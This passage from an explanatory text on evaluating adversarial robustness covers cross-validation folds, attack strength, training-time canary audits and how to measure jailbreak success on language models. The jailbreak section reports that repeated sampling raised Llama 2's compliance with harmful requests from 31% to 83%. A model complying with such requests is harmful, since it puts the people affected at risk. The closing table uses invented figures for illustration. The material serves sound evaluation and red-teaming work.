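| Repeated random splits | One per split | Yes | Partly | Yes |
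| K folds | K | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The last two methods only partly capture variation in the training images, because the training sets overlap and all come from one dataset. A fresh test set also shows whether researchers have overfitted to the old one.

Repeated splits help researchers agree. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) points out that two people with the same dataset can disagree about statistical significance because they drew different splits. It proves that this source of variation shrinks to zero as the number of splits grows.

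A researcher who can do only five runs usually learns more from five splits than from five seeds on one split, because changing the split can change the seed as well. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared the two approaches on simulated data, with 20 runs each. For a small neural network, 20 runs on one frozen split reduced the variance as much as making the test set 2.1 times as large. For ridge regression, which involves no randomness, they did not reduce the variance at all. Reshuffling the data for each run gave more precise results for the same amount of training.

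Tuning can take more compute than the folds themselves, since a strict procedure repeats the search for good settings every time. Bouthillier and colleagues tuned once and then varied everything else, including the data and the seed. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run was tuned afresh. Depending on the task, the hundred runs were as precise as 2 to 100 fully independent runs. Runs that varied only the initial parameters never matched the precision of more than about two independent runs.

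### Stronger attacks or more folds

Extra training runs use computation that could have gone into attacking one network harder. Suppose the attack error is 5 points and the sampling error is 1. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.1 points. Halving the sampling error reduces it only to 5.0, while halving the attack error reduces it to 2.7. Attack errors of this size have been common in the field, and some have exceeded 50 points.

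The credit-scoring study combines folds with a doubtful attack. One of its attacks, DeepFool, searches for a small change to the input that alters the model's prediction. A logistic regression trained on DeepFool examples had 81.4% accuracy on unaltered loans and 81.5% under DeepFool. An effective attack can't raise accuracy, so the study may have reused adversarial examples built for another model. Averaging over folds would not correct that.

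Folds also don't correct for altered images that no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit the original category. If so, robust accuracy on this benchmark has a practical ceiling near 90%, and good models are marked down for some answers that aren't wrong.

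Sampling error can also be larger than the error from using a weaker attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that its shortened attack gave accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the RobustBench leaderboard, while the standard error from its smaller test sample is about 1 point. If the attack error is 0.5 points, halving it would reduce the combined error from 1.12 points to 1.03, while halving the sampling error would reduce the combined error to 0.71.

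The priority objection is therefore about the order of work. A researcher can strengthen the attack on one network until new losses, more steps and more restarts stop lowering the network's accuracy, and only then train the networks for the other folds and run the finished attack on each. For a new kind of defence, most of the effort should go into strengthening the attack.

### Vulnerable images behind the average

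A mean of 50% is compatible with 90% robust accuracy on trucks and 10% on cats. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that evaluators should look for a defence's weakest points, and do so by planting difficult examples in the training data:

1. Use a reference model to find the 1% of training images whose correct label looks easiest to overturn within the budget.
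2. Give each image the label of the most likely wrong category, without changing the image. These images are the canaries.
3. Train the defended network on the altered dataset.
4. Keep the canaries for which the network has learned the wrong label.
5. Attack each one, trying to restore the correct label.

With Mądry's adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the last step succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries that the network had learned. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on 36.82% of the images it had classified correctly. A budget of 4/255 was enough for 61.13% of the canaries. For two certified defences, no attack on a canary succeeded within the certified distance.

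Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluations miss systematic failures. The gap is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because they chose canaries that were already easy to flip and then trained the network to give them labels that conflict with those of similar images. The network may give the wrong label only in a small region around each canary. When they chose canaries at random for the defence TRADES, the attack still restored the correct label for 54% of them, while the ordinary attack succeeded 39% of the time. Relabelling alone may therefore explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would use equally borderline images with their correct labels.

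They also report that the audit shows differences between defences that robust accuracy does not show. The attack restored the correct label for 91% of learned canaries with Mądry's method, 89% with MART (another form of adversarial training) and 64% with TRADES. But the three networks had learned 67%, 81% and 98% of their canaries, respectively. As a share of all canaries, the attack succeeded on 61%, 71% and 63%, so TRADES no longer stands out.

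Folds can help the evaluator find vulnerable images without planting any. Every image is held out once, so the evaluator can record the smallest change that fools the network for each of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, instead of for only 10,000. These measurements come from K networks, so they show which images are difficult for the training method rather than for a single network. The evaluator can also report the least robust category next to the mean without further training.

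### Models too large to retrain

Most evaluators can't retrain a large language model five times to measure its robustness, and those who reach it through an API can't retrain it at all. Bouthillier and colleagues note that when the model is given, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. Folds still apply to anything the evaluator fits on top of the model, such as a jailbreak detector and its alarm threshold. For the language model itself, dividing the prompts into folds adds nothing, because without refitting, the mean over five equal folds is just the overall success rate. The evaluator samples prompts instead, and the margin of error depends on the number of independent prompts.

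*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but the new one had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had only one.

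Repeated attempts can matter far more than the choice of prompts. An earlier study reported that Llama 2 complied with 31% of a set of 160 requests when asked once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that it complied at least once with 83% of the same requests when asked up to 50 times at a more random setting. The standard error from sampling 160 requests is only about 4 points, far smaller than the 52-point gap between these results. The two studies used different judges (the programs that decide whether a response counts as harmful), which may explain some of the gap.

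The judge's errors can also violate the second condition. Suppose two language models each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it flags 90% of the first model's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. Testing more prompts would make this false difference look more certain.

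When no attack succeeds, the sample size determines how much the result can prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the case of 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench. If a model responds harmfully to a share p of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful response is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 0.57%, so a clean result supports the claim that the rate is below about one in 174. It doesn't support much stronger claims. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass 59.4% of the time, since

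$$(1-0.001)^{520}=0.594$$

Related prompts make the result weaker. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction divides their number by 1.9, so they count as about 274 independent prompts. If an attacker adapts each prompt to the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur also recommends running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness, since a failed attack means little if it would have failed there too.

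The unit of measurement also has to match the claim. Kaur cites a test in which Anthropic gave Claude 2 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users see individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the published results don't include the number of harmful responses.

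### A worked reporting table

The following table uses invented figures to show how a paper could report a new image defence. The first four rows use five random folds of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a new network for each fold. The last row is for a network trained on all 50,000 training images. Scores are accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Access level | Attack | Budget | Queries or steps | Split design | Fold scores | Mean and 95% interval |
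|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Standard settings | Five folds | 50.9, 51.8, 50.2, 51.6, 51.0 | 51.1 ± 1.2 |
| White-box | Adaptive PGD with BPDA | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1,000 steps | Five folds | 47.6, 48.7, 47.2, 48.5, 48.0 | 48.0 ± 1.2 |
| Black-box, scores | Square Attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20,000 queries | Five folds | 58.3, 59.5, 57.9, 59.0, 58.8 | 58.7 ± 1.2 |
| White-box | Per-example worst case of the three | ℓ∞, 8/255 | All of the above | Five folds | 47.1, 48.3, 46.6, 48.0, 47.5 | 47.5 ± 1.3 |
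| White-box | Per-example worst case, rerun on the released network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | All of the above | Official test set | One score | 48.4 ± 1.0 |

The fold intervals include the correction for overlapping training sets and apply to the training method. The interval in the last row uses the binomial formula and applies only to the released network, which may score slightly higher because it trained on more images. None of the intervals accounts for adversarial examples that all three attacks missed. With AutoAttack alone, the paper would have reported 51.1 ± 1.2, an interval entirely above the worst-case mean of 47.5.
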